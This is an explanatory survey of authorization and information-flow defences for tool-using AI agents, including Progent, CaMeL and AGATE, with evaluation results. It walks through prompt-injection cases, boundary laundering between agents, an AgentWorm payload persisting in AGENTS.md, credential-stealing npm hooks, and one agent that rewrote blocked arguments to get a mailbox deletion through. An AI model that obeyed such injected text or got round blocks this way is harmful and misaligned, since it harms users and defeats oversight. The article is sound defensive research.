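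| Policy | New information | Calls the policy allows | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | The user's request | Search for that email from Alice | Initial policy |
| P2 | The email asks for a summary of recent mail, posted to the user's Slack | Also read 20 recent emails, look up Slack details, send Slack messages | Expansion, needs approval |
| P3 | The user's Slack name is "alice" | As P2, but Slack messages only to "alice" | Narrowing, automatic |
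| P4 | One of the emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to eve@evil.com | As P3 | None |
| P5 | An error message about the blocked email | As P4 | None |

Under P4, the agent reads the hidden instruction and tries to follow it by calling the email tool with Eve's address and the contents of the inbox. No rule in P4 allows that tool, so Progent blocks the call and returns an error. The agent then completes the user's request by posting the summary to Slack, which P5 allows.

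### Why the permissions cannot grow on their own

The model that updates the policy also reads the emails, so Eve's instruction might fool it too. It could propose a P4 that allows mail to her address. Progent checks whether the proposed policy allows anything the old one didn't, without trying to detect whether the model has been fooled.

Let A(P) be the set of all tool calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ is a narrowing if

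A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

and otherwise it is an expansion. The code can't check this by listing the calls, because an email could have endlessly many recipients and texts. Progent instead uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can make a logical formula true. A policy allows a call when none of its forbid rules match and at least one of its allow rules does. If Φ_P(v) stands for that condition on arguments v, the solver checks for each tool that

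for all v: Φ_P′(v) ⇒ Φ_P(v)

In effect, it searches for a counterexample, a call that the new policy would allow and the old one would refuse. The change from P2 to P3 has no counterexample, because P2 already allowed Slack messages to anyone, including "alice". If the model proposes adding mail to Eve, that mail is a counterexample. Replacing "alice" with "bob" would also count as an expansion, because it would newly allow a message to Bob, even though the new policy would be no larger than the old one.

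Progent applies narrowings automatically and holds expansions for approval. Between approvals, then, the policies form a chain

A(P⁽⁰⁾) ⊇ A(P⁽¹⁾) ⊇ A(P⁽²⁾) ⊇ …

Each automatic step can only remove calls, so repeating these steps can never add one. Shi and colleagues call this property monotonic confinement. It holds even if an attacker completely controls what the updating model writes.

The solver can't distinguish good expansions from bad ones. The step from P1 to P2 was necessary, but text in an email prompted it, just as text in an email would have prompted Eve's expansion. Somebody still has to decide which expansions to approve. Progent reduces the number of proposals by first asking the model whether an update might be needed, without showing it the tool's result. The model sees the result only if it answers yes.

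The guarantee also depends on Shi and colleagues' assumption that the user's own request is benign, which means the model writes P1 from trusted text alone. A user who pastes a stranger's message into the request would break that assumption.

An organisation can add its own fixed rules, which Progent checks before the task's policy. If a fixed rule forbids a call, the model can't write a policy that allows it. Progent also skips the task's policy when a fixed rule allows a call, so a broad fixed rule can permit calls that the task's policy would have blocked.

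### What Progent's tests measured

AgentDojo is a benchmark with simulated banking, Slack, travel and office tools. Each attack test combines an ordinary task with an instruction the attacker has hidden in the data a tool returns. The benchmark measures how often the attack succeeds and how often the agent completes the user's task. Agent Security Bench (ASB) also hides instructions in the agent's environment, using ten kinds of agent and five attack templates. In Shi and colleagues' tests, the attacker controls outside data but can't change the model or its standing instructions, so the results don't cover implants in the weights.

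With Progent, attack success fell from 39.9 to 1.0 percent on AgentDojo and from 70.3 to 3.9 percent on ASB. The agent and the policy writer both used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Shi and colleagues had the system approve every policy expansion automatically to imitate a careless user, so these figures don't test the approval gate.

Other settings on AgentDojo show which parts matter:

| Setting | Attack success |
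|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| Initial policy, never updated | 2.5% |
| All updates accepted | 1.0% |
| Narrowings accepted, expansions refused | Slightly below 1.0% |
| A person reviews the initial policy and every expansion | 0% |

Most of the improvement comes from the initial policy, which the model writes before the agent has read anything hostile. The zero in the last row is a best case, because Shi and colleagues assumed a reviewer who understands security, refuses unrestricted use of the payment tool and rejects malicious addresses. That reviewer would have little to review, however, since only 6 percent of policy updates on AgentDojo were expansions.

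The results held up when other models wrote the policies, with attack success staying below 5 percent. Rules outside the model also helped when the agent was already fairly resistant to attack. They cut attack success from 6.8 to 0.5 percent with Claude Sonnet 4, and from 4.8 to 0.3 percent with Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist injection.

On ASB, most of the remaining failures involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Shi and colleagues doubt that even a person could tell them apart without knowing which tools to trust. Handwritten rules that identified the trusted tools reduced attack success to zero.

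Attacks may succeed much less often against newer models, even without a defence. Kodathala ran 20 combinations of task and attack from AgentDojo's banking suite on two undefended 2026 models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and no attack succeeded on either. But models still differ a lot on other attacks. In Kodathala's own set of eight scenarios, the fully tested models refused between 38 and 100 percent of the scenarios, and the most expensive of the 15 models refused only half.

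### Where to put the broker

Progent can run inside the harness, while the other three systems put the decision, or the power to act on it, somewhere else.

| System | Where the broker sits | What stops a call that avoids it |
|---|---|---|
| Progent | In the harness, or between the harness and outside tools | Nothing in Progent itself |
| aiAuthZ | On a separate machine | Missing credentials, if the broker holds them all |
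| Sovereign Execution Broker | In front of the cloud infrastructure | The infrastructure, which accepts changes only from the broker's identities |
| Faramesh | Between the agent and the program that runs each action | That program, which requires a signed permit |

Progent's version inside the harness takes a few lines of code and can cover built-in tools. The alternative, a proxy, needs no changes to the agent. It covers tools reached through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, but not those built into the harness. Kodathala objects to the whole arrangement, arguing that a permission system inside a compromised process is compromised too. An agent with a shell on that machine might be able to change the broker's code or its policy file, and preventing this requires separate controls.

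aiAuthZ moves the broker to a machine for which the agent has no credentials. It also verifies who is asking. Each user signs each message with a secret key, and every tool call must carry the identifier of the latest verified message. An email can claim that the owner has approved a payment, but it can't change whose authority the broker applies.

Kodathala tested this on nine attacks from a study of live agents. The full design stopped all nine, while a version with rules about tool arguments but no identity check stopped four. In the other five, an impostor used a tool that the owner legitimately needs, so a rule that ignores identity must either allow both or block both. But the identity check doesn't stop an injected instruction that runs under the real owner's authority, as it would for the employee paying the Acme invoice.

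By default aiAuthZ only returns a verdict, and the harness runs the call. A compromised harness could ignore the verdict unless the broker also holds the credentials. Kodathala did not compare aiAuthZ with Progent on the same benchmark, so no measurement shows how much protection the separate machine adds when the rules are the same.

He and Yu's broker is the most thorough of the four at removing authority and reachable targets. To change the infrastructure, an agent submits a proposal to an admission service, which may issue a signed certificate naming the operation, the target and the parameters. When the agent asks to go ahead, the broker checks that the request matches the certificate, that the certificate is valid and unused, and that neither the policy nor the system has changed in the meantime. It then creates temporary credentials for that action and carries it out. The credentials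 last 60 seconds on Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, and 900 seconds on Amazon's cloud, the shortest time Amazon allows. The cloud accounts refuse changes from any identity on the agents' side other than the broker's.

He and Yu ran 1,000 cases of each of nine faults, including reused certificates and lost contact with the service that revokes them. No unauthorised change got through. This is reassuring about the code, but the tests cover the faults that its designers had in mind, and nobody was looking for others. The broker will also carry out a harmful action if the admission service has certified it. He and Yu acknowledge this and do not assume that every validator in that service is reliable.

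Faramesh ties each permit to the hash of one canonical action. The program that runs the action refuses if the permit is missing, has expired or belongs to a different action. In Fatmi's test, none of 10,000 direct calls without a permit succeeded, and none of a million duplicate requests caused an action to run twice. However, Fatmi reports "coverage" of 0.9993 in normal operation, where 1 would mean that nothing ran without a valid permit. Fatmi attributes the gap to faults and malformed requests deliberately introduced in the test. The gap is hard to reconcile with a barrier that nothing can bypass, and the only evidence is the developer's own benchmark on one workstation.

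### How a broker fails

An unmediated path is the worst failure, because the broker can work perfectly and still not stop the action. The action leaves no entry in the broker's log, so finding it requires comparing the log with the records of the systems the broker protects. If a payment appears in the bank's records but has no matching decision in the log, it bypassed the broker. In addition to central storage of credentials, Kodathala suggests putting the agent on an internal network whose only way out is the broker, so that a forgotten tool can't reach outside systems without going through it.

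When a rule is too broad, the log records the harmful call as allowed. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) criticises the common practice of approving a whole tool or account before work begins, when nobody yet knows which calls the agent will make. The big cloud providers' permission systems can limit the kinds of tool an agent may use, but the agent's credential doesn't record which task justifies a call. An agent asked to tidy up one test database may therefore have permission to delete any database. Permissions that go unused for months suggest that a rule is too broad, and an owner can remove them before an attacker uses them. Even under tight rules, several calls that are each allowed can together cause harm.

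A further problem with Progent is that a model writes the policy. Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, call this "deterministic enforcement of non-deterministic policies" and argue that hostile text in a tool's result could persuade the model to loosen the rules. Their account leaves out the solver, which in the current version stops the model from loosening the rules without approval. But they are right that enforcement can be no better than the policy, and the solver can't help if the initial policy, P1, is too loose. An owner could look for this by having the model write P1 several times for the same request and using the solver to compare the versions. If only some versions allow a call, the task probably doesn't need it.

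Shi and colleagues also approved every policy expansion automatically, as a careless user might, and attacks still succeeded only 1.0 percent of the time. Attacks aimed at the policy writer, such as hidden text telling it to allow all tools, raised that figure only marginally. These are good results, but they apply to GPT-4o. With every expansion approved, Eve's address stayed out of the policy only because the model refused to propose it, and a better attack or a weaker model could change that. Logs can reveal a careless approver, who grants nearly every request within seconds. Careful approvers can also make mistakes if a request covers more than it shows them.

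Finally, some attacks involve no forbidden tool call. A compromised agent might tell an employee that Acme has changed its bank account, and the employee makes the payment himself. The broker has nothing to refuse, and its log looks normal. Shi and colleagues exclude from Progent's scope both harmful text and attacks that steer the agent towards one legitimate option over another. The 1.0 percent therefore leaves out two AgentDojo attacks of the second kind, which try to make the agent choose a different hotel. The company would have to catch the false bank details through its ordinary payment checks, for example by calling Acme on a number it already has.

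### What the rules cost in usefulness

Progent's results suggest that an agent can still get its work done under a broker's rules. Shi and colleagues report that, without an attacker, agents using Progent completed about as many tasks as agents without it, with at most a marginal reduction on some models. Under attack they completed more, because the agent could carry on with the user's task after the broker blocked the attacker's call. A cruder defence, which chose the permitted tools for each task but ignored their arguments, reduced usefulness more and stopped fewer attacks, because it had to allow all uses of the email tool or none.

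Kodathala reports less favourable results for a gateway that allowed payments only to known payees on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Without an attack, both models completed 100 percent of their tasks undefended and 80 percent with the gateway. Under attack, the gateway reduced Gemini 3 Flash's completion rate from 60 to 40 percent, while Fable 5 completed no tasks with or without it. No attack had succeeded without the gateway, so in this test it reduced task completion with no measurable security benefit. A model-side defence, which marked outside text so that the model could recognise it, also reduced Fable 5's completion rate to 80 percent when there was no attack. Two attacks succeeded against Gemini 3 Flash with this defence.

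When there was no attack, the entire drop in usefulness came from one blocked payment. The test was therefore too small to show that rules reduce an agent's usefulness by a fifth in general. Still, an owner who writes a strict list of payees should expect to block some legitimate payments.

Delay is a smaller problem for most uses. aiAuthZ's policy decision takes at most 0.03 milliseconds. He and Yu's broker typically adds 28.2 milliseconds to a change on Kubernetes and 136.9 on Amazon's cloud, mostly because it checks the live system and creates new credentials. That hardly matters when an agent is changing a firewall, though He and Yu say it is too slow for control loops that run in microseconds. In a simulated workload, the broker's strictest setting refused 4.2 percent of requests because the target had changed since the approval. Under that setting, even a change to a description causes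 a refusal. If the broker goes down, every agent that depends on it stops making changes.

Some of the lost usefulness can be recovered. The payment that Kodathala's gateway blocked was a legitimate first payment to a new payee, and a rule that checks only the list of payees can't distinguish it from fraud. The broker could hold such payments for a person to approve while still refusing bulk deletions outright. The company would get its 20 percent back, as long as the person checks who the payee is.

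## Stopping harm made of permitted steps

A broker that checks each tool call separately can approve every step of a theft. An agent's job may require it to read confidential files and to email people outside the company. If it reads the customer list and then emails it to a stranger, neither call breaks a rule. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, calls this tool chain abuse and points out that checking calls one at a time can't detect it.

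Banning either the reading or the sending would break Matsuoka's theft chain, but then the agent couldn't do its job. A control can instead allow or block each call based on what the agent has already done. Progent's policies can become stricter during a task, but a language model has to propose each new restriction, and a fooled model may never do so.

### Removing the power to send

Tallam's design puts every decision in one policy engine, which he calls the reasoning plane. Four other planes carry out its decisions: network, identity, endpoint (the machine the agent runs on) and data. For each proposed action, the engine evaluates

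⟨p, π, s, h⟩

Here p is the chain of people and agents on whose behalf the action happens, π is the agent's current plan, s is the state of the session and h is the history of earlier decisions. Once s records that the agent has read confidential content, the engine can refuse an external message that it would otherwise allow. It could also act before the agent has read anything, by refusing a plan to read confidential content and then send an external message. But a compromised agent could submit a harmless-looking plan, so the record of what it has read is the safer input.

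Tallam built only the core of the policy engine, which took a few microseconds per decision. Nobody has tested the full architecture on a live agent benchmark.

The network company Cloudflare has a more detailed design for removing powers. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model* describes a "Trust Ratchet", which permanently removes capabilities from a task when a declared event occurs. His example is an agent that checks a company's accounts every night.

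1. The task starts with permission to fetch a report from the payment processor, read two ledgers, open a support case with a vendor and post one summary to the finance team.
2. The agent fetches the report. The policy marks it as protected, so the harness holds it back from the model.
3. The harness and the network controls close the paths to the processor and to vendor support, and each confirms that it has done so. Only then does the harness release the report.
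4. The agent reads the ledgers. One entry contains a hidden instruction to attach the full account history to a support case.
5. The agent tries to open the case, and the harness refuses. A direct connection to the same destination also fails, because the network controls block it separately.
6. The agent posts its summary, which can contain only a status and numerical totals. It has no free-text field in which to hide an account history.

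The second step must come before the third because, if the harness released the report first, a parallel call could send it out before the paths closed. If any control fails to confirm, the harness keeps the report blocked.

A person can't restore the lost powers during the task either. Work that needs them must start as a new task. Protected data can enter that task only under a classification at least as strict as before, unless an authorised person lowers it. Without this rule, the agent could get around the ratchet by handing the report to a new copy of itself.

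Silverlock acknowledges that data could still leak through an allowed destination that has been compromised, and that a broad ratchet will deny harmless work. His own example seems to have this second problem, because the agent can discover most discrepancies only after reading the report, when it can no longer open a support case about them. He proposes using such denials as evidence for improving the next task's permissions, but he reports no experiment measuring how many there would be.

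### What a memory of earlier steps adds

Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues measured both sides of this trade-off for coding agents in *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026). They wrote 12 attacks and 12 ordinary programming workflows, each with five steps, and ran them through three sets of controls.

| Control | Attacks stopped | Ordinary workflows blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal rules for the task, with no memory of earlier steps | 8 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
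| A one-bit lock that closes after any untrusted or sensitive read | 12 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Graded labels on sessions and files | 12 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

The first row shows results for the rules a perfect policy writer would write. They allow exactly the tools, programs, folders and web domains that the ordinary workflows need, so careless rules didn't cause the four misses.

Two of those misses depended on earlier steps. In one attack, the agent read a poisoned bug report and then ran a permitted shell program. In the other, one agent read a secret and wrote an encoded form of it to a shared file, notes.txt. A second agent then read the file and posted its contents to a permitted domain.

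The other two attacks that the first control missed depended on what a file contained. One unpacked an archive with an entry designed to extract outside its folder, and the other wrote an executable program into the workspace. The two controls with memory also inspected file contents, which the first control didn't, so remembering earlier steps explains only two of the four extra attacks they stopped.

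The graded labels work as a pair, ℓ = (τ, σ), attached to every session and file. The first part is a level of trust, and the second is a level of secrecy:

Trusted ⊑ Sanitized ⊑ Derived ⊑ Untrusted

Public ⊑ Sensitive

The symbol ⊑ means that the restrictions increase from left to right. When an agent B reads a file f, its label becomes

ℓ(B) ← ℓ(B) ⊔ ℓ(f)

where ⊔ takes the more restrictive value of each part. Writing a file passes the agent's label to the file in the same way. An agent whose label is Sensitive can't use the network or run arbitrary shell commands, however trusted its sources are.

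In the notes.txt attack, the first agent becomes Sensitive when it reads the secret, and so does the file when the agent writes to it. The second agent becomes Sensitive when it reads the file, so the harness blocks its post. The encoding makes no difference, because the label depends on which reads and writes took place, not on the text. Updating the labels takes about 24 microseconds a step, even in a 50-step session.

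### When labels spread too far

Combining two labels always keeps the more restrictive one, so a long session tends to end up under heavy restrictions, a problem called over-tainting. With the one-bit lock, this blocked ten of the 12 ordinary workflows. Each of the ten began with something from outside, such as a bug report or a crash log, and the lock then stopped the agent from editing code or running tests. The other two workflows never read anything from outside.

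Hegelich and colleagues respond with finer labels and controlled ways to lower them. After the agent turns a bug report into a structured summary, the agent's label drops from Untrusted to Derived. It can then edit files and run tests without a network connection, but it still can't run arbitrary commands or send anything out. Clearing the Sensitive label requires code that removes the secrets or a person's approval, and cleaning up a file's format isn't enough.

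The summary is the weak point. If a model writes it, the attacker's instruction could survive in it, and the agent would by then be able to edit code again. The agent still couldn't send data out, but it could plant a flaw in the software it was working on.

The absence of blocked workflows also needs some caution, because the tests used prepared tool calls with no live agents, and the workflows lowered their labels at explicit points that suited the work. With only 12 workflows, this result is statistically compatible with a true blocking rate of up to 26 percent. On a separate set of 132 single-step attacks, the same system at first stopped 124. It stopped all 132 only after Hegelich and colleagues added five rules for attacks it had missed.

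Over-tainting is worse when an agent serves several people. Suppose Alice may see revenue figures and Bob may not. If the agent answers Bob using a document only Alice may read, it leaks information, but if it uses only what both may read, it becomes much less useful to Alice. Silverlock suggests labelling each retrieved item and comparing its label with the permissions of the person asking, but he considers the problem unsolved.

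### Tracing the material in each call

A label on a whole session also restricts calls that have nothing to do with the secret. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) is designed to be more precise by checking whether the material in an outgoing call came from a protected source. It separately checks whether anyone authorised the call.

In one example, a maintenance guide tells an agent to copy a "deployment check" value from a local file into a DNS record, part of the public directory that computers use to find each other. The value is actually the server's password for another service, and whoever controls the DNS domain can read it. AGATE is designed to handle this as follows.

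1. Before the session, the operator lists the permitted tools, protected files and trusted destinations.
2. When the agent reads the file, AGATE stores fingerprints of its text in 12-character pieces, along with the source.
3. When the agent proposes the DNS update, AGATE looks for authority. This can come from the operator's list or from an approval recorded by the harness, but never from text that claims someone approved it.
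4. AGATE compares the outgoing value with its fingerprints. The value matches the file and the destination isn't trusted, so AGATE refuses the call.

An approval covers one exact set of arguments, so changing the recipient requires a new one. By default, it expires after 30 minutes or three uses. In one test, a poisoned memory file claimed that the user had approved certain refunds indefinitely. AGATE refused the refund call because no real approval existed and no tools had been approved in advance. If the operator had broadly permitted the refund tool, the call would have passed the approval check, and only the check on data would have remained.

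Zhang and colleagues collected 153 records of attack chains they had run, including attempts the model refused. They ran 76 of these chains on two harnesses without AGATE, for 152 runs, but give no overall success rate. In one of two other unmonitored batches, the text openly described the attack, and agents carried it out in 12 of 46 runs and refused in 24. In the other, the attack looked like routine work, and agents carried it out in 23 of 52 runs and refused in only 9. The batches used different attacks, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the idea that models struggle to refuse harm made of ordinary steps.

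The 252 monitored runs covered 63 scenarios, each run twice on each of two harnesses. AGATE could only flag suspicious calls on OpenCode, but it could block them on DeepSeek Harness. Twelve scenarios were built around business tools such as refunds and messaging. A call with the targeted tool and recipient appeared in all of these on OpenCode but in only 2 on DeepSeek Harness.

These counts aren't good evidence for blocking. In those rounds, the instruction that carried the scenario's content reached OpenCode but never reached DeepSeek Harness, so some attacks in DeepSeek Harness may not have started. Zhang and colleagues say the counts don't measure the benefit of enforcement.

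One of the two calls on DeepSeek Harness was a legitimate message, but the other was a real failure. AGATE blocked an attempt to delete a mailbox permanently, but the agent rewrote the arguments and its new call to the simulated deletion tool went through. Translation or paraphrase could defeat the text match in the same way. The design decodes common encodings, but the tests didn't cover this.

AGATE also blocks legitimate work, refusing at least one call in 6 of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios. Of the eight refusals, five came from legitimate reuse of text, two came from files with matching names, and one correctly applied the operator's rules. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how many tasks failed as a result.

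They fixed one cause of false refusals by checking only the parts of a call that transmit data. An agent's description of a command often repeats something it has just read, and ignoring those descriptions removed all four false refusals of this kind. Legitimate reuse in the transmitted text is harder to handle, because copying a paragraph into a report looks the same as stealing it. They leave the operator to specify which sources' data may go to which destinations.

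### Fixing the plan before reading the data

CaMeL prevents untrusted text from choosing the agent's actions. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that it divides the agent's work between two models. A planning model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, then writes a Python program that calls the tools. A quarantined model processes untrusted text but can't call tools. An interpreter runs the program, records what each value depends on, and can check policies before each tool call.

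Suppose a user asks for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack. The program reads the database, has the quarantined model summarise the result, and sends the summary to Julie. If a database entry contains an instruction to email the data to ruth@email.com, the instruction may corrupt the summary, but it can't add a step that sends an email, because the planning model finished the program without seeing the entry.

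Peters-Gill and colleagues call this control-flow integrity. Untrusted data can determine which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't add new ones. If the program issues a refund when a complaint reports a broken product, an attacker can still trigger a refund by writing such a complaint. CaMeL's policies can limit what data goes into each call, for example by blocking an email that would send private data to someone who isn't allowed to read it.

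Giving each agent CaMeL reduced the success rate on 112 industrial maintenance tasks shared among several agents by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The average drop for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, was 13.4 points.

Most failures occurred because the planning model had to commit to a program before seeing any data. In Progent's example, the user asks an assistant to do whatever Alice's email requests. This would be very hard for CaMeL because its planning model can't read the email. The program may also continue with the wrong data. In several runs, an agent couldn't find records for the requested dates or machine and returned nearby ones instead, and the program didn't detect the substitution.

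### Passing work between agents

CaMeL's protection can disappear when one agent gives instructions to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran the Julie task with three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A coordinating agent asked a database agent for the applicants and summarised the answer. It then told a notification agent to send the summary to Julie, and included the summary in that instruction.

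The notification agent treated the whole message as a request from its user. Its planning model therefore read the attacker's text and wrote a program that sent the data to Julie and to ruth@email.com. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted data becomes a trusted instruction when it crosses from one agent to another. They also prove that any system with at least two agents and one tool that returns untrusted data is vulnerable to it for some user request, provided the agents are flexible enough to pass one tool's result to another.

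Multi-CaMeL splits each message between agents into an instruction and a set of named variables. To send a summary, for example, the coordinating agent would write "send the provided content to the recipient" and put the summary in a variable. The second agent's planning model can read the instruction but not the variable's value. The interpreter enforces this separation by refusing any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

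They tested it on a version of AgentDojo that divides the work among several agents, with 949 attacked tasks for each model and setting.

| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | With CaMeL on each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

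When CaMeL was applied to each agent, every attack that still succeeded used boundary laundering. On the maintenance tasks, multi-CaMeL reduced attack success by a further 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest models.

CaMeL made little difference to the newest models on this benchmark because few attacks succeeded against them even without it. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that these models are safe, because attackers who adapt to a model have had some success against every frontier model in a large public competition.

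All these tests also ran without any policies on data, so the results show that multi-CaMeL prevents hijacked plans, but not how well it stops theft through a plan that legitimately reads private data and sends messages.

The interpreter also has a known gap. Suppose a program changes a variable from "normal" to "urgent" only if an untrusted email contains a certain word. If the word is absent, the variable stays "normal", and the interpreter may label it trusted even though its value depended on the email. That value could then end up in an instruction to another agent. The argument for multi-CaMeL's security assumes that the interpreter catches every dependency, which the current code doesn't do.

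### One approval, several effects

Many systems ask a person to approve risky actions, but a single approved command can contain many steps. *Agent Approval Laundering* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026; a different team from AGATE's) examines what happens after someone approves a coding agent's command. In one case, an agent working on Vite, a widely used web development tool, asked to install the project's software packages. The approval record named the command correctly, but the installation also ran a script from the project and wrote a file, neither of which the record mentioned.

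They call this approval laundering. If Rep(b) is the set of effects named in the approval and Eff(τ) is the set that actually occurred, there is a gap when

Eff(τ) ⊄ Rep(b)

The approval for Vite listed only running a process, but the command also wrote a file. This was harmless, but an attacker who can change the project's scripts can make the same command do something much worse. AGATE's rule that an approval covers only exact arguments wouldn't help, because the agent runs exactly what the person approved. A more sophisticated rule based only on the approval record can't fix the problem either, because it must treat a harmless installation and a malicious one the same if their records are identical.

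In 40 of 111 cases, the approval record omitted at least one kind of effect. Adding general knowledge of what the commands do reduced the number of such cases to 17, and reading the project's settings reduced it to 13. In one case, a call to look up documentation also contacted a remote server, and reading a 123-byte settings file would have shown this in advance.

Zhang and colleagues therefore propose predicting a command's effects from those files and adding the prediction to the approval request. On 17 new workflows, the predictions included an average of 92.6 percent of the kinds of effect that occurred, and the number of undisclosed effects fell from 10 to 3.

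This makes approvals better informed, but it may not make them much safer. The predictions use six broad categories, such as "file" and "network", and don't include the destination or purpose. Most installations download something, so a warning about network use would appear for both harmless and malicious ones. Silverlock compares frequent approval requests to the old Windows prompts that people learned to click through without reading.

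Approval rules can also miss an action because they cover only one way of doing it. A rule that requires approval for external email doesn't stop an agent from reaching the same person by sharing a document. Tallam would require approval for the underlying capability, so that any way of reaching an outsider needs it. That helps when the broker can determine what a call can do. When it can't, as with an installation script from a stranger, it is safer to run the command where it can't read secrets or send them out.

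## Keeping policy out of the agent's reach

A broker is of little use if the agent can edit its rules. An agent with an ordinary file tool could add the shell to its own list of permitted tools, and the broker, following its rules, would then allow every shell command. Policy therefore has to be immutable, meaning here that neither the agent nor anything it reads can change it. Authorised people still need to be able to change it, for example to add a new supplier to a company's list of payees.

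Only the broker's rules are policy in the strict sense, but the harness also acts on other files, such as startup prompts, which hold the model's standing instructions, and hooks, which are commands it runs at set moments. Anyone who can write to these files can give the agent permanent instructions, so the files need the same protection as the broker's rules.

In Matsuoka's deletion chain, this control acts on the dormancy and peer replication stages. If configuration files are protected from unauthorised writes, a harmful rule can't lie dormant in them, and agents can't infect each other by getting each other to rewrite them. The control doesn't stop harmful rules in shared memory or in the model's weights.

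### A worm that lives in a startup file

In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026; a different team from AGATE's) tested what can happen when agents can edit their own instructions. They used an unmodified copy of OpenClaw, the agent framework whose sandbox is off by default. Each OpenClaw agent keeps its working procedures in a file called AGENTS.md, which it can change with its own file tool. The harness puts this file into the model's prompt at the start of every session without checking where its contents came from.

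The worm is a piece of text, and it spreads in three phases.

1. Persistence: an infected agent persuades another agent to add the text to its AGENTS.md.
2. Execution: at the next start, the harness loads the file, and the agent carries out the attacker's instructions as if they came from its owner.
3. Propagation: another line in the file makes the agent pass the worm on when it posts in a shared channel.

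The experiment combined three delivery routes (a web page, a malicious skill and a direct message) with three payloads and five models, with 50 trials of each combination, for a total of 2,250. The payloads collected information about the machine, wasted its computing resources or fetched new orders from the attacker's server. The infected agent had up to three attempts per trial, each lasting up to eight conversation turns, and a trial counted as a success only if all three phases worked.

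The worm succeeded in 63 percent of trials, ranging from 40 percent with Kimi-K2.5 to 84 percent with Minimax-M2.5. The malicious skill worked most often, at 82 percent, compared with 55 percent for direct messages and 51 percent for web pages. Repeated attempts raised the success rate considerably. With DeepSeek-V3.2, it rose from 54 percent on the first attempt to 78 percent after up to three.

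Zhang and colleagues then restarted infected agents five times in each of 90 further trials. The worm's text was still in the startup file in all 90. The agents probably left it there because the harness presents that file as its own instructions. In tests that allowed up to five hops from agent to agent, the worm averaged 4.8 hops when it spread through a malicious skill but only 3.0 through direct messages, because the models gradually paraphrased the text until it stopped working.

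These results may overstate how fast such a worm would spread in practice. Real channels are busier than the test channel, and a person might notice one agent asking another to rewrite its instructions. None of the five models tested came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. But the weakness extends beyond OpenClaw. An adapted version of the attack succeeded in 57 percent of trials on Hermes Agent, a separate framework, compared with 91 percent for the same model and route on OpenClaw. Hermes scans new skills for suspicious patterns, and its scanner blocked the original payloads every time but passed all three reworded ones.

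### Agents that carry the worm without acting on it

OpenClaw already has controls that might stop the worm, so the team switched them on and repeated the tests with four of the models.

| Control | Worm stayed in the startup file | Attacker's commands ran | Agent passed the worm on | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 71% | 76% | 65% |
| Shell restricted or switched off | 75% | 0% | 70% | 0% |
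| Sandbox | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Restricting the shell did as well as the sandbox in the last column, but the restricted agents still carried the worm and spread it almost as often as before. Zhang and colleagues call them "asymptomatic carriers". Such an agent becomes dangerous if someone later relaxes the restriction, and in the meantime it can infect an agent with more authority.

Restricting the shell doesn't stop the agent from editing AGENTS.md, because OpenClaw's file tool is separate from the shell. The sandbox confines the file tool too, and everything the agent writes is deleted with the temporary container when the session ends. Each combination had few trials, but the result follows from how the sandbox works, regardless of what the model decides. The sandbox does not stop an agent from obeying a hostile message for the rest of the session.

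Written warnings did much less. General advice to be careful, taken from real community templates, lowered the worm's success rate from 65 to 55 percent. Telling the model to treat outside content as data lowered it to 53 percent. The most effective warning, which told the agent never to change its own workspace files on instructions from outside, lowered it to 37 percent. When that warning failed, the model had usually read it in the same file as the worm's text, given the two equal weight and followed the more concrete one.

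Few owners seem to use the control that works. In April 2026 the team analysed 82 OpenClaw configuration files published on GitHub, and none enabled the sandbox. Only three restricted commands. Another control, requiring a login to reach the agent, appeared in 51 files, but a login doesn't stop a worm that arrives through a channel the agent has already joined. These figures aren't a reliable estimate for all OpenClaw users, because many of the files were templates or backups and people who publish their settings may be less careful than others.

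### Hooks that run without the model

Unlike AgentWorm, the Mini Shai-Hulud worm didn't need to persuade a model. It spread through npm, the public registry of JavaScript packages. On 19 May 2026, an attacker used one stolen maintainer account to publish 639 malicious versions of 323 packages in about an hour, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits Hundreds of npm Packages in AntV Ecosystem*.

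Installing one of these packages ran a program that stole credentials. Carlsen-Phelan's *Mini Shai-Hulud targets AI coding agents* explains that the program also left two files in the developer's project. One added a hook to Claude Code's settings that ran the credential stealer again at the start of every session. The other ran it whenever someone opened the folder in the code editor VS Code. The Claude Code hook ran before the developer typed anything and produced no prompt or visible output. The program also searched the computer for other projects and added the hooks to those.

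An earlier wave, which began on 11 May, left similar files. Security Boulevard's *The TanStack npm supply chain attack that hit 170 packages* (2026) points out that uninstalling the package doesn't remove them, so opening the project afterwards brings the credential stealer back.

Carlsen-Phelan calls this the first real attack to persist through coding-agent sessions, but Snyk's *TanStack npm packages compromised* dates the technique to an earlier wave on 29 April. Both companies sell security products. Attackers have kept using the technique. WorkOS's *The npm worm that installs itself into your coding agent* (2026) describes a wave that began on 4 August and planted the same kinds of hook.

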